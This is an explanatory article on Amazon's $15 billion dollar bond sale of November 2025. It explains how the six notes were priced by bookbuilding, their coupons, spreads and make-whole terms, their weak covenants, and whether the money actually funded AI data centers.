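# Amazon's $12 billion bond sale of November 2025 and the borrowing behind its AI data centers

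## What did Amazon sell in November 2025?

On 17 November 2025 Amazon.com, Inc., the American online retailer and computing company, borrowed $15 billion by selling bonds. A bond, or note, is a tradable loan on which the borrower pays interest and which it repays on a fixed date. This was Amazon's first sale of US dollar bonds in three years. Amazon and its largest rivals were spending heavily to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and most press reports treated the sale as a way to fund that construction. Four months later Amazon borrowed far more, and the trade publication IFR, in *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever*, put the company's total borrowings at $122 billion, up from $58 billion at the end of October 2025.

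### From the filing to the cash

Amazon began the sale on a Monday with its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025), which described six notes and named Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley as managers of the sale. A company that offers bonds to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, setting out the terms, the risks and its own finances. Amazon's preliminary version left the amounts, interest rates and repayment dates blank because the company and the banks would settle them with investors during the day.

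The $12 billion figure came from the press. *Amazon seeks US$12b from first US bond sale in three years*, a Bloomberg story by Gambale, Mutua and Smith, reported that Amazon wanted to raise about that much in as many as six parts, citing people with knowledge of the matter who asked not to be named because the details were private. Harshita Mary Varghese of Reuters repeated the figure, crediting Bloomberg. She reported from Amazon's filing that the sale would have as many as six parts and that no size was given, and Amazon did not immediately respond to her request for comment. The same day, the Financial Times put the figure in the headline of *Amazon joins Big Tech bond rush with $12bn debt sale* (2025) and discussed the sale alongside Amazon's rising spending on AI infrastructure. Amazon's filings contain no $12 billion target; the first gave no amount, and the next gave $15 billion.

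Bloomberg updated its story as orders came in, and TTNews carried the later version as *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*. It still gave $12 billion as the goal but added an emailed statement from Amazon, which said the money would "support business investments, fund future capital expenditures, and repay upcoming debt maturities". In the prospectus, Amazon had promised only to use it for "general corporate purposes". Neither wording mentions AI. Reporters and analysts inferred the connection from what Amazon was spending its money on at the time. That inference is reasonable, but lenders could not have required Amazon to spend the money on AI.

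Amazon filed the missing numbers the same day. Its *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), dated 17 November, lists six notes totaling $15 billion. Reuters then replaced the anonymously sourced figure with this total. Its *Amazon to raise $15 billion in first US bond sale* (2025) cites the filing for the total but still credits Bloomberg for the size of the demand and the price talks on the longest note.

The sale closed on Thursday 20 November, three business days after the two sides agreed the price. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice companies file to report important events, records that investors paid $14.961 billion. Amazon received about $14.926 billion of this, before its own legal and filing costs, and the banks kept the other $35 million or so as their fee.

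Amazon had last sold dollar bonds on 29 November 2022. Its *Prospectus Supplement* for that offering lists five notes worth $8.25 billion. The longest ran for ten years, compared with forty in the 2025 sale. The new sale was also bigger than Amazon's $12.75 billion sale in April 2022. In *US IG Wrap*, a weekly report on the bond market, Hoffman and Laniyan called it the company's largest since an $18 billion deal in 2021.

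### How one of the bonds works

Amazon sold six bonds, and the one due in 2035 illustrates the main terms used in market reports. Amazon borrowed $3.5 billion through this bond, a sum called the principal, and must repay it on 20 November 2035, the bond's maturity. Until then Amazon pays a coupon of 4.650%, which is the yearly interest as a percentage of the principal. This comes to $162.75 million a year, half paid each May and half each November.

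The smallest piece an investor could buy had a principal of $2,000. On 17 November it was priced at 99.755% of principal, or $1,995.10. Its owner receives $46.50 twice a year for ten years and then $2,000 back. A buyer who paid that price and keeps the bond to maturity earns a yearly return of 4.681%, called the yield. The yield is slightly higher than the coupon because the buyer paid slightly less than Amazon will repay.

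The gap between coupon and yield is tiny here, but it can grow once investors start trading a bond. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide for small investors, gives the example of a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon, which yields 5.31% to someone who buys it at 90% of its principal. Price and yield move in opposite directions. If interest rates rise, nobody will pay full price for an old bond with a low coupon, so its price falls until its yield is competitive again. Amazon's payments stay the same whatever happens to the price.

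On the day of the sale, Amazon's note due in November 2035 yielded 0.55 percentage points more than a US government bond due the same month, which yielded 4.131%. The extra yield over a government bond of similar maturity is called the spread. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so Amazon's spread was 55 basis points. Investors consider the US government about the safest borrower in dollars. They want a higher yield from a company because it might fail to pay and because its bonds are harder to sell quickly. On a $3.5 billion note, each basis point costs Amazon $350,000 a year, so the whole spread costs about $19 million a year.

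The split is useful for tracking Amazon's borrowing over time. Government yields rise and fall with inflation and central bank policy, which have little to do with Amazon. The spread is a much closer measure of what lenders think of Amazon itself, although it also changes with conditions across the bond market.

The six notes are tranches, or bonds of different maturities sold in one offering. They fall due in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2035, 2055 and 2065. Offering several maturities lets Amazon borrow from different kinds of lenders. A fund that may need its money back soon can buy the three-year note, while a life insurer with pensions to pay in the 2060s can buy the forty-year one. The range of maturities also spreads out the dates on which Amazon must repay the principal. Longer loans usually pay more because interest rates have more time to move against the lender. Amazon's coupons range from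 3.900% on the shortest note to 5.550% on the longest, and the six notes together cost it about $700 million in interest a year.

Most buyers also look at a credit rating, an agency's grade of the risk that a borrower will default, or fail to pay on time. Amazon reported ratings of A1 from Moody's, AA from Standard & Poor's and AA- from Fitch on the term sheet. These are the fifth, third and fourth highest of the ten ratings that each agency classes as investment grade, meaning that it judges the borrower unlikely to default. The notes are senior unsecured debt. If Amazon goes bankrupt, their owners would be paid before any subordinated lenders, but they have no claim on a particular warehouse or data center.

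Amazon is the issuer, which means it owes the money. The underwriting banks gather orders, buy the notes from Amazon at a small discount and sell them to investors. Twenty-five firms, led by the three lead banks, took part in this sale and earned $35 million, or about 23 cents for every $100 of notes sold. The investors are the lenders. They can sell their notes to others at any time, and Amazon then pays whoever holds them.

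Bondholders have a narrower interest in Amazon than shareholders do. As the SEC points out, a bondholder receives only interest and principal, however profitable the company becomes. If AI makes Amazon twice as rich, the owner of the 2035 note still gets $46.50 every six months. That owner cares about whether Amazon will be able to pay in 2035.

### What Amazon builds with its money

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network cables to keep them running. Much of the space in an AI data center goes to chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units. These chips train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well on a large number of examples, and they run the finished model each time someone asks it a question.

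One of Amazon's largest data centers is Project Rainier. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) described it as a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs itself. The AI company Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a stake, uses the cluster to build and run its Claude models. *Amazon Raises $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bond Sales* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) puts the facility's cost at $11 billion, nearly three quarters of what the bond sale raised.

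Anthropic is a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing. AWS's clients range from start-ups to government agencies, and they pay for processing and storage as they need it instead of owning the machines. Earlier in November 2025, AWS had signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the use of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over seven years. Amazon also trains its own models, called Nova, and uses AI in its shopping assistant and Alexa speakers. In the third quarter AWS, the division that needs the data centers, accounted for $33.0 billion of Amazon's $180.2 billion in sales but $11.4 billion of its $17.4 billion in operating profit.

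A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold large amounts of bonds that same autumn.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in 2026 that AWS, which rents out computing, must pay cash for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear six months to two years before it can profit from them, according to Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). Amazon's capital expenditure, or spending on assets that last for years, was $34.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 61% more than a year before. Reuters reported an expected total of around $125 billion for the year.

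Two further measures show whether a company can afford this by itself. Operating cash flow is the cash its business generates before capital expenditure, and free cash flow is what remains after it pays for property and equipment. In the twelve months to September 2025, Amazon's operating cash flow was $130.7 billion. It spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales of old equipment and from incentives. That left free cash flow of $14.8 billion, down from $47.7 billion a year earlier.

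Amazon was still covering its spending with its own cash flow when it sold the bonds, though with much less left over. Borrowing had funded almost none of the building up to then. Over those twelve months Amazon took on $746 million of new long-term debt and repaid $6.3 billion. The week before the sale, analysts at JPMorgan, one of the banks that would manage it, wrote that Amazon had so far relied mainly on its own cash flow and that this was an "opportune" time to add debt. Semafor's *Amazon raises $15B in latest Big Tech bond sale* (2025) recalls that in the spring of 2025 this reliance had been an argument for staying calm about AI spending, because the technology giants were paying out of profits, whereas the builders of railroads and fiber-optic networks in earlier booms had borrowed.

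In November 2025 Amazon borrowed $15 billion by selling dollar bonds, some of which it will not have to repay until 2065. It did so even though it held about $70 billion in cash and near-cash at the end of September and its business was generating more cash than a year before. Amazon also had plenty of cash when it last sold dollar bonds, in 2022. Bloomberg's *Amazon Kicks Off Five-Part Bond Sale in Second Deal of the Year* (2022) quotes the analyst Robert Schiffman, who pointed to $59 billion of cash and wrote that "funding isn't needed".

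## How was the price set, and why did $12 billion become $15 billion?

Amazon's banks priced the six notes by bookbuilding, which means they proposed a spread, collected orders from investors, and then cut the spread as long as enough investors stayed. On 17 November 2025, investors placed about $80 billion of orders and withdrew roughly half of them as the spread fell. The remaining orders were still more than enough for Amazon to borrow $15 billion instead of the $12 billion the press had reported earlier that day.

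### A sale in one day

Amazon had done much of the paperwork for the sale almost three years earlier, in a registration statement filed with the SEC on 3 February 2023. This kind of filing, known as a shelf registration, describes in general terms the securities a company may want to sell. The company can then sell them at short notice, adding only a supplement about the particular offering. A shelf registration lasts three years, and Amazon has since replaced this one. Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2026), from a sale in June 2026, refers to a new prospectus dated 6 February 2026.

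Standing documents save frequent borrowers a lot of time. *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020), a report by IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, describes first-time borrowers spending one or two weeks presenting themselves to investors. A frequent borrower can announce a sale, take orders for a few hours and fix the price the same day. Banks rarely leave the orders open overnight, because the market might move. The speed suits borrowers better than lenders, who may have only hours to read the documents. In the autumn of 2025 lenders also had little warning. One investor told Hoffman and Laniyan that the big technology companies "don't speak to banks before they announce".

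After Amazon filed its preliminary prospectus, the banks gave investors a first indication of the price, called initial price talk. The 40-year note started at a spread of about 115 basis points over Treasuries (US government bonds), according to an early Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Banks normally open well above the spread they expect to end with. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) explains that a generous opening builds momentum and guards against the outcome banks fear most, a sale with too few buyers. Investors also expect the guidance to move only downward and in very few steps, according to the *Primary Market Handbook* (2015), a guide to selling bonds from the trade association ICMA. A bank that opens too low therefore has no easy way to correct itself.

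Fund managers then sent the banks orders stating how much they wanted to buy and at what spread. Investors can still withdraw their orders if they dislike the final price. Amazon's order book, the total of these orders, reached about $80 billion. The banks cut the guidance on the 40-year note to 85 basis points, which became the final spread.

At the end of the process, the borrower and the banks agree on the final size and spread, and the banks divide the notes among the investors. By then, the banks had agreed with Amazon to pay for all of the notes if they took any, so they would have had to keep any they couldn't sell. That risk was small because they had already seen the investors' orders.

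Investors paid for their notes on Thursday 20 November. Trades in existing bonds normally settle after one business day, so anyone who wanted to resell the new notes earlier in the week had to arrange a later delivery date with the buyer.

### How much demand was there?

The $80 billion order book probably overstates how much investors wanted to lend Amazon, because some of them probably asked for more notes than they wanted. A fund that wants $50 million of notes and expects the banks to give each investor a third of its order has a reason to ask for $150 million. The way banks divide up notes can reward a large order. According to IOSCO, they consider order size, along with the borrower's preferences, the length of the client relationship and how long the investor is likely to hold the notes. When orders exceed the amount on sale, banks may also cut them all in proportion, which leaves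 larger orders with more notes.

It is less clear how often investors inflate their orders. Some regulators told IOSCO that it was not common, but bankers in GlobalCapital's *Bad mouthing price talk* thought it was. They were discussing a $1.5 billion bond from the Russian oil company Gazprom Neft, whose order book had peaked at $15.5 billion. Amazon is a much safer and better-known borrower, so that case may be a poor guide to its sale. Funds also have a reason to limit the practice, since one that asks for $150 million might get it all if other investors drop out.

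Investors may also withdraw orders they didn't inflate. An insurer might want the 40-year note at a spread of 100 basis points but not at 85. The peak of the book includes its order, although Amazon never sold at the spread the insurer wanted. The peak would therefore overstate demand at the final price even if nobody exaggerated.

Amazon's order book shrank by around 50% as the spreads came down, sources told Hoffman and Laniyan, who thought demand had proved "a bit soft". Hotchkiss and her co-authors studied 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023. On average, the spread fell by 25 basis points during the sale, from 159 to 134, and the order book shrank by 18.6%. The spread on Amazon's 40-year note fell by 30 basis points, only slightly more than average, but Amazon lost a far larger share of its orders.

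Hotchkiss and colleagues measure how sensitive investors are to price by dividing the percentage fall in the order book by the fall in the spread. In their sample, each basis point cut from the spread reduced orders by about 0.8% on average. The same calculation for Amazon gives about 1.7%, or twice as much. This figure is rough because it divides the fall in orders for all six notes by the spread cut on the 40-year note alone.

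Price-sensitive investors are good for borrowers. If a slightly higher yield attracts many new buyers, the banks do not need to offer much extra to be sure of selling all the bonds. Hotchkiss and colleagues find that bonds with more price-sensitive demand sell at lower spreads and leave less profit for the first buyers. They also find that demand is usually less sensitive for large offerings than for small ones, which makes Amazon's figure more unusual.

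Bankers were not very worried about the lost orders. One told Hoffman and Laniyan that investors become more sensitive as a bond approaches its fair price, especially when they expect Amazon to be back the following year. Investors could also be choosy because so many technology companies were selling bonds that autumn. In Europe, GlobalCapital's *Waiting for the drop* described investors pulling a quarter of their orders for a British building society's £350 million bond after the final spread came in 10 basis points below guidance, and treated such exits as a sign of a more mature market. Another GlobalCapital article, *Heavy primary spread tightening has no place in a bull market*, put more of the blame on banks. It argued that opening far above the expected spread helps when investors are nervous, but when they are already keen to buy, it mainly attracts orders that will later be withdrawn.

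Orders fell by half, which suggests that Amazon pushed the price close to the limit of what investors would accept. The drop is weak evidence that they doubted Amazon's ability to repay, because investors with such doubts would have had little reason to order even at 115 basis points.

### Why Amazon took the extra $3 billion

Orders peaked at $80 billion, which was 6.7 times the reported target of $12 billion and 5.3 times the $15 billion that Amazon sold. Investors then withdrew half of their orders, leaving about $40 billion, or 3.3 times the target and 2.7 times the final amount. That was close to normal. Hoffman and Laniyan wrote that deals that week still drew orders worth about three times their size, and Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* cites Bloomberg data showing an average of about four times for US high-grade deals in 2026.

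Borrowers routinely increase the size of a bond sale when orders are strong, which banks call "upsizing". Amazon gave no reason for the increase in its filings. The simplest explanation is that enough investors were willing to lend another $3 billion at spreads Amazon was willing to pay. The $12 billion may also have been a cautious opening figure, much as 115 basis points was a generous opening spread.

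Amazon could not have borrowed all $40 billion on the same terms. Some of the remaining orders were probably still inflated, and some buyers would have sold their notes as soon as they could. Banks like to keep a surplus of orders so that a few late withdrawals or quick sales do not push the price below what other investors paid. A much larger sale would have used up that surplus, and Amazon would have needed to offer a higher yield to attract new lenders.

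### What each note costs

The final terms appear in Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2025).

| Maturity | Size ($ billion) | Coupon | Treasury yield | Spread (basis points) | Final yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2028 | 2.5 | 3.900% | 3.608% | 30 | 3.908% |
| 20 November 2030 | 2.5 | 4.100% | 3.724% | 40 | 4.124% |
| 20 March 2033 | 1.5 | 4.350% | 3.905% | 47 | 4.375% |
| 20 November 2035 | 3.5 | 4.650% | 4.131% | 55 | 4.681% |
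| 20 November 2055 | 3.0 | 5.450% | 4.733% | 75 | 5.483% |
| 20 November 2065 | 2.0 | 5.550% | 4.733% | 85 | 5.583% |

In every row, the Treasury yield plus the spread equals the final yield. For the ten-year note, 4.131% plus 0.55% makes 4.681%. The banks measured the notes in the last two rows against the same Treasury, due in August 2055, because the US government does not sell 40-year bonds. The longer note's spread therefore includes 10 basis points for lending to Amazon for another decade.

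In its previous dollar sale, in November 2022, Amazon sold a ten-year note at a spread of 95 basis points and a yield of 4.703% (Amazon 2022). Three years later the spread was 40 basis points lower, but the yield was almost the same. Lenders were asking much less for the risk of lending to Amazon, but a rise in government yields had offset nearly all of the saving.

Amazon owes $702.5 million a year in interest on the notes, an average coupon of about 4.68%. That total comes from multiplying each note's size by its coupon and adding the results. The same calculation using the spreads gives about $83 million, so roughly 12% of the interest is what lenders charged for lending to a company instead of the government. The rest reflects the general level of interest rates.

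Lowering the spread on the 40-year note from 115 to 85 basis points saves Amazon 0.30% of $2 billion, or $6 million a year. Over forty years that comes to $240 million, before discounting future savings to today's value. The banks don't deserve credit for all of this, because they chose the high starting point. It would be fairer to compare the note's yield with the yields on Amazon's older bonds.

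### The new-issue concession

The prices of Amazon's existing bonds gave the banks a guide to what investors would accept. Suppose an old Amazon bond with ten years left had a spread of 50 basis points. Investors could buy that one, so Amazon might have to offer 55 to sell billions of dollars of new notes in one day. The extra 5 basis points would be the new-issue concession, the additional yield a new bond offers over the same borrower's existing bonds.

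Siani (2022) models the market for new corporate bonds and splits the spread on a new bond into a premium for buying at issue (the concession) and the spread at which the bond trades afterwards. Investors may value the two parts differently. A fund that plans to resell within days cares mainly about the concession, because it hopes the price will rise until the new bond yields no more than the old ones. An insurer that will hold the bond for decades cares less about a few basis points at the start than about whether the whole yield is adequate.

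Hoffman and Laniyan described that week's concessions as minimal but gave no figure for Amazon. As a rough check, trading after the sale suggests that Amazon offered very little extra yield. If it had offered far too much, other investors would have rushed to buy the notes and the spreads would have dropped. On Friday 21 November, after a volatile week for technology shares, the notes' spreads opened between 2 basis points below and 4 basis points above their levels at the sale. By comparison, in the sample studied by Hotchkiss and colleagues, the yield on a new bond fell by an average of 2.5 basis points by its first day of trading, after adjusting for wider market movements.

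The evidence is imperfect because banks may support the price of a new bond by buying it in the market, as Amazon's preliminary prospectus disclosed. The banks also hope for more business from both Amazon, which wants a low yield, and the investors, who want a high one. Affiliates of the lead banks were also among the lenders under some of Amazon's credit facilities. IOSCO recommends that banks keep the borrower informed of decisions that affect the price and let it state its preferences before they set the price.

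Borrowers tend to pay a larger concession when demand for their bonds is weaker. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon had offered extra yield to attract buyers to a $25 billion sale.

### Why Amazon received less than $15 billion

Investors paid $14.961 billion for $15 billion of bonds because the banks rounded the coupons down. They set each coupon at a multiple of 0.05%, slightly below the yield investors had agreed to, and lowered the price to make up the difference. The discount was largest on the 40-year note, which sold at 99.474% of its principal.

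The banks took their fee out of this money before passing it on. Amazon's final prospectus for the 2022 sale shows the same steps for a $1.25 billion two-year note. Investors paid 99.933% of the principal, the banks kept 0.080%, or $1 million, and Amazon received 99.853%. Fees are usually higher on longer notes, which helps explain the higher average of about 0.23% in 2025.

The discount and the fee together left Amazon with $14.926 billion, about 0.5% less than it must eventually repay.

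### Who buys a three-year note, and who buys a forty-year one?

The 40-year note yields 5.583% and the three-year note 3.908%, but many investors prefer the shorter one because its price is much steadier. If interest rates rose by one percentage point straight after the sale, the price of the three-year note would fall by about 3% and that of the 40-year note by about 14%. The longer note would lose more because its owner would receive a below-market coupon for 40 years rather than three.

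A fund whose clients can withdraw their money at any time cannot easily risk a 14% loss. The natural buyers of the three-year note are short-term bond funds, banks and companies with spare cash. They get their principal back in 2028 and need to judge only whether Amazon will still be solvent then, which is much easier than judging whether it will be solvent in 2065.

Life insurers and pension funds, by contrast, have promised payments that stretch decades ahead, and when interest rates fall they need more money today to cover those promises. A 40-year bond also gains value when rates fall. If they bought three-year notes instead, they would have to keep reinvesting the money at whatever rates were then on offer. The longer bond can therefore be safer for them, even though its price moves more.

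Amazon's filings do not name the buyers. Amazon had more need to reach both groups as its borrowing grew. The following March, it offered as many as 19 notes in two currencies. Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly 50 billion in bonds* (2026) quotes Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights as saying at the time that the hyperscalers "need to tap every investor base".

### Repaying early

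Amazon may repay any of the notes before they mature. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages can often save money this way, by refinancing when interest rates fall. If Amazon did the same, its lenders would get their money back when new bonds paid less, so the notes contain a "make-whole" clause that requires Amazon to compensate them.

The clause sets the price at the larger of two amounts. One is the principal. The other is the present value of the payments that investors would have received, meaning the sum that would produce those payments if it earned a given rate of interest. For $100 of principal, and leaving aside interest already owed since the last payment date, the formula is:

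P = c/(1 + r/2) + c/(1 + r/2)² + … + (c + 100)/(1 + r/2)ⁿ

Here c is half the yearly coupon and n is the number of half-years remaining. The rate r is the Treasury yield for the time remaining plus a fixed margin, and Amazon must pay more when r is lower. The margin is 5 basis points for the 2028 note, 15 for the 2055 and 2065 notes, and 10 for the other three.

If the 2035 note had five years left and the five-year Treasury yield had fallen to 3%, r would be 3.10%, c would be $2.325 and n would be 10. Under the formula, Amazon would have to pay about $107.13 for each $100 of principal. Repaying the entire $3.5 billion note would cost $250 million more than the principal. If investors still wanted a spread of 55 basis points on Amazon's debt, the note would be trading at only about $105, so its owners would gain from early repayment. Amazon would lose because the repayment price is calculated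 using a rate 10 basis points over Treasuries, while Amazon would have to pay 55 over Treasuries to borrow.

If the Treasury yield had instead risen to 5%, the formula would give about $98, and Amazon would have to pay the full $100. Amazon could not save money in either case by replacing the note with a new one. The right is more useful when Amazon has another reason to repay a debt early, such as a merger or a reorganization, and is willing to pay to do so.

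The compensation ends shortly before maturity, on the par call date. From then on, Amazon can repay the notes at their principal plus any interest owed. This date falls one month before maturity for the 2028 and 2030 notes, two months before for the 2033 note, three months before for the 2035 note and six months before for the two longest notes. The formula treats the par call date as the end of the loan, so it counts the 2035 note as having five years left in August 2030 rather than November 2030. The window lets Amazon replace a maturing note when the market is favorable instead of having to borrow on the day the note falls due.

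Amazon must give the owners 10 to 60 days' notice to use either right. It can also buy its notes in the open market, which would be cheaper than paying $100 whenever higher interest rates have pushed their price below that.

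## Must the money be spent on AI data centers?

Amazon may spend the $14.9 billion it received on almost anything, because investors bought the notes under a prospectus that allows "general corporate purposes." Amazon's more specific email and the headlines about AI are not legally binding.

In the prospectus, Amazon says those purposes may include repaying debt, acquisitions, investments, working capital (money for day-to-day operations), investments in subsidiaries, capital expenditures and buying back its own shares. Amazon may also spend the money on other things, and can keep it in interest-bearing securities until it needs the money. The list is poor evidence of what Amazon planned, because the same seven items appear in the same order in the general prospectus it filed in February 2023, almost three years before the sale.

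The email is more informative because it is narrower, leaving out share buybacks. TTNews's unnamed sources had listed buybacks as a possible use, perhaps because they were paraphrasing the prospectus. Still, if Amazon had spent all the money on buybacks, noteholders could not have demanded it back.

Even Amazon's capital expenditure doesn't all go to AI. When the company announced in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, it named robotics and satellites alongside AI and chips.

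### What would Amazon have done without the loan?

Money is interchangeable, and once investors had paid for the notes, their money mixed with what Amazon receives from shoppers and AWS customers. Nobody can trace a particular dollar to a particular building. Suppose a family with $30,000 in savings borrows $20,000 and buys a $20,000 kitchen. If they would have bought the kitchen anyway, the effect of the loan was to let them keep their savings.

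The same test works for Amazon. What matters is the difference between what it did with the loan and what it would have done without it. Those differences must add up to the amount borrowed:

loan = extra building + extra acquisitions and investments + extra debt repaid + extra share buybacks + extra cash held + other funding avoided

The last term covers money that Amazon would have raised another way, such as through a bank loan. Nobody can observe what Amazon would have done without the bond sale, so outsiders have to estimate each term from its accounts.

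A loan being close in size to a purchase doesn't show that it paid for that purchase. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the SEC for the first quarter of 2026, the company spent $15.4 billion on acquisitions and other investments, a category that covers stakes in private companies such as OpenAI. That is close to the $15 billion it had borrowed in November. But in the same quarter, Amazon also spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment and took in $53.4 billion from new long-term debt, so its borrowing and spending could be matched in several ways.

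### Old debts, buybacks and cash

Some of Amazon's bonds were about to mature. A $1.25 billion note from the 2022 sale fell due in December 2025, and OpenCapital, a financial data site, puts Amazon's debt repayments for that quarter at $1.26 billion. A $2.75 billion note from 2021, with a coupon of only 1.00%, fell due in May 2026. The two notes total $4 billion, about 27% of the November sale. Another $8.8 billion of long-term debt falls due in 2027, bringing the total to $12.8 billion. Looking two years ahead, one could therefore describe the sale as mostly refinancing.

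Amazon's later borrowing makes that description hard to accept. A company that borrows only to refinance ends up owing about as much as before, but in the twelve months to March 2026, Amazon took on $68.4 billion of long-term debt and repaid $5.0 billion. Refinancing also indirectly helps pay for building, because repaying the old notes from its own cash would have left Amazon with that much less for data centers.

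Little evidence suggests that the money went to shareholders. Amazon bought back no shares in 2023, 2024 or 2025, although its board had authorized it to buy another $6.1 billion. The cost of repurchased shares on its balance sheet was $7.837 billion at the end of both December 2025 and March 2026, so it bought none in the first quarter of 2026 either. Large buybacks later in the year would have been odd, because Amazon was already spending more than its business brought in.

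There is a much stronger case that the bond sale added to Amazon's cash reserve. Amazon's cash and near-cash rose from about $70 billion at the end of September 2025 to $90.1 billion at the end of December, an increase bigger than the whole bond sale. Part of this was seasonal, because shoppers pay for Christmas presents weeks before Amazon pays its suppliers. The balance normally drops once Amazon has paid them, and in the first quarter of 2025 it fell by $12.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose by $14.6 billion instead, because of the new borrowing.

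At the end of March 2026, Amazon held $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. Without the $53.4 billion it borrowed that quarter and the $14.9 billion it borrowed in November, it could have spent just as much and still had about $75 billion. The data centers under construction that winter would probably have gone ahead without the November notes, whose first effect was to increase Amazon's cash reserves.

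### Why the headlines can still be fair

A reader who sees the sale linked to AI data centers may want to know why Amazon borrowed, which is a separate question from what the loan changed. To understand why, it helps to ask whether Amazon would still have sold the bonds if it were not building AI data centers.

Without its spending on AI, Amazon probably would not have borrowed on this scale. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that free cash flow over twelve months had gone from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. Its net spending on property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion, which it attributed primarily to AI. If that spending had stayed flat and operating cash flow had been the same, free cash flow would have been about $52 billion. That estimate is too high, since some of the operating cash flow came from customers of the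 new data centers, and not all of the extra spending was on AI. Even so, the difference is large enough that Amazon would have had little need for new debt.

The timing also fits borrowing for future construction. When Amazon sold the November notes, its cash flow still covered its construction, and it referred in its email to *future* capital expenditures. A company that expects to spend far more next year has good reason to borrow before it runs short, while lenders are keen. On this reading, the extra cash Amazon held that winter was partly meant for later construction. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that by October 2026 investors were worrying about how fast Amazon was using up its cash, and that its chief executive still expected $220 billion of capital spending that year, largely on AI data centers.

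It is reasonable to say that Amazon borrowed because of AI data centers, but less accurate to say that these bonds paid for them. Amazon did not promise lenders that it would build any.

### What lenders gave up

Lenders who cannot control how a company spends their money can protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in a debt contract that restrict what the borrower may do. Amazon's notes have very few covenants. A November 2012 contract, called an indenture, governs the notes. In the risk factors, Amazon advises buyers not to treat the indenture's covenants "as a significant factor in evaluating whether to invest".

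The notes do not require Amazon to keep its income, cash flow or net worth above any level. A bank loan might require a company to keep its debt below, say, three times its yearly earnings. If demand for AI computing collapsed in 2030 and Amazon's earnings halved, a bank with that clause could ask for collateral or a higher interest rate before Amazon missed a payment. The owner of a 2035 note could not demand either as long as Amazon kept paying interest, even as the note's price fell.

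Amazon may also borrow more without limit. In a bankruptcy, lenders of equal rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. If $60 billion were left to cover $60 billion of claims, they would all get their money back. If Amazon had borrowed and lost another $60 billion, they would get 50 cents on the dollar.

Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of December 2025 to $119.1 billion three months later, and the owners of the November notes had no vote on it. They were not necessarily much worse off, because Amazon still held part of the new money as cash and had bought assets with much of the rest. Amazon can also sell more of the same notes without asking the existing owners, and it does not plan to tell them if it does.

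New lenders may get a stronger claim on Amazon's assets than existing noteholders have. Suppose Amazon borrowed $30 billion against data centers worth $30 billion and later went bankrupt. Those lenders would be repaid first from the data centers, and the noteholders would have to share whatever else remained. Amazon may also sell a data center and rent it back, which JPMorgan had suggested it might consider, according to TTNews. Once Amazon had spent the proceeds, the building would no longer be among the assets available to repay noteholders, and the landlord would be another creditor with a claim on the rest.

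No clause stops Amazon from borrowing $100 billion and paying it all out as a dividend, which would make shareholders richer and leave noteholders with a weaker borrower. Amazon may also repay other lenders early, so a bank could get its money back before Amazon ran into financial trouble, while the owner of a note due in 2065 would still be waiting for repayment.

Amazon's bonds don't let their owners sell them back to the company if a takeover damages its credit rating, as many corporate bonds do. A buyer could pay for Amazon with borrowed money and then make Amazon responsible for the debt. If that raised the yield on the 40-year note by two percentage points, the note's price would fall by about a quarter, and its owners would have to sell at a loss or hold the note until 2065. Few buyers could afford Amazon, so this is probably the least worrying of the missing protections.

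Another weakness of the notes comes from the way Amazon is organized. Only the parent company, Amazon.com, Inc., owes the money, while its subsidiaries run most of the business. If a subsidiary owned data centers worth $50 billion and owed $40 billion to chip suppliers, landlords and its own lenders, those creditors would be paid first from its assets, and only the remaining $10 billion would reach the parent and its noteholders. Lawyers call this structural subordination. It applies even though the notes are "senior", because that word describes their rank among the parent's own debts.

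### What lenders can still enforce

Amazon's main promise is to pay the interest and principal. It defaults if it is more than 30 days late with interest or fails to repay the principal on the due date. It also defaults if it breaks another promise in the contract and does not fix the breach within 90 days of a formal notice. After a default, immediate repayment of the whole note can be demanded by the trustee, a company that acts for the noteholders, or by investors who own at least a quarter of the note. For the 40-year note, a quarter is $500 million of principal. If Amazon goes bankrupt, the full amount falls due automatically.

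These rights apply to each note separately. A default on the 2028 note would not necessarily be a default on the 2065 note, so owners of the 2065 note might have to wait while owners of the 2028 note pressed their claims.

Amazon also promises not to merge into another company, or sell substantially all its assets, unless the successor company takes over the debt. This stops Amazon from moving its whole business to another company and leaving the debt behind, though it can still sell a large part of the business. A majority of a note's owners can agree to change many of its terms, but Amazon cannot cut an owner's interest or principal, or delay repayment, without that owner's consent.

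### Why lenders accept so little protection

Lenders accept these terms because they think Amazon is very unlikely to default. At the end of 2025, its balance sheet showed $411 billion more in assets than in liabilities, so the assets could have lost half their stated value and still covered the liabilities. That margin might be smaller in a crisis, because used AI chips could sell for much less than their value in the accounts, especially if other companies were selling them at the same time.

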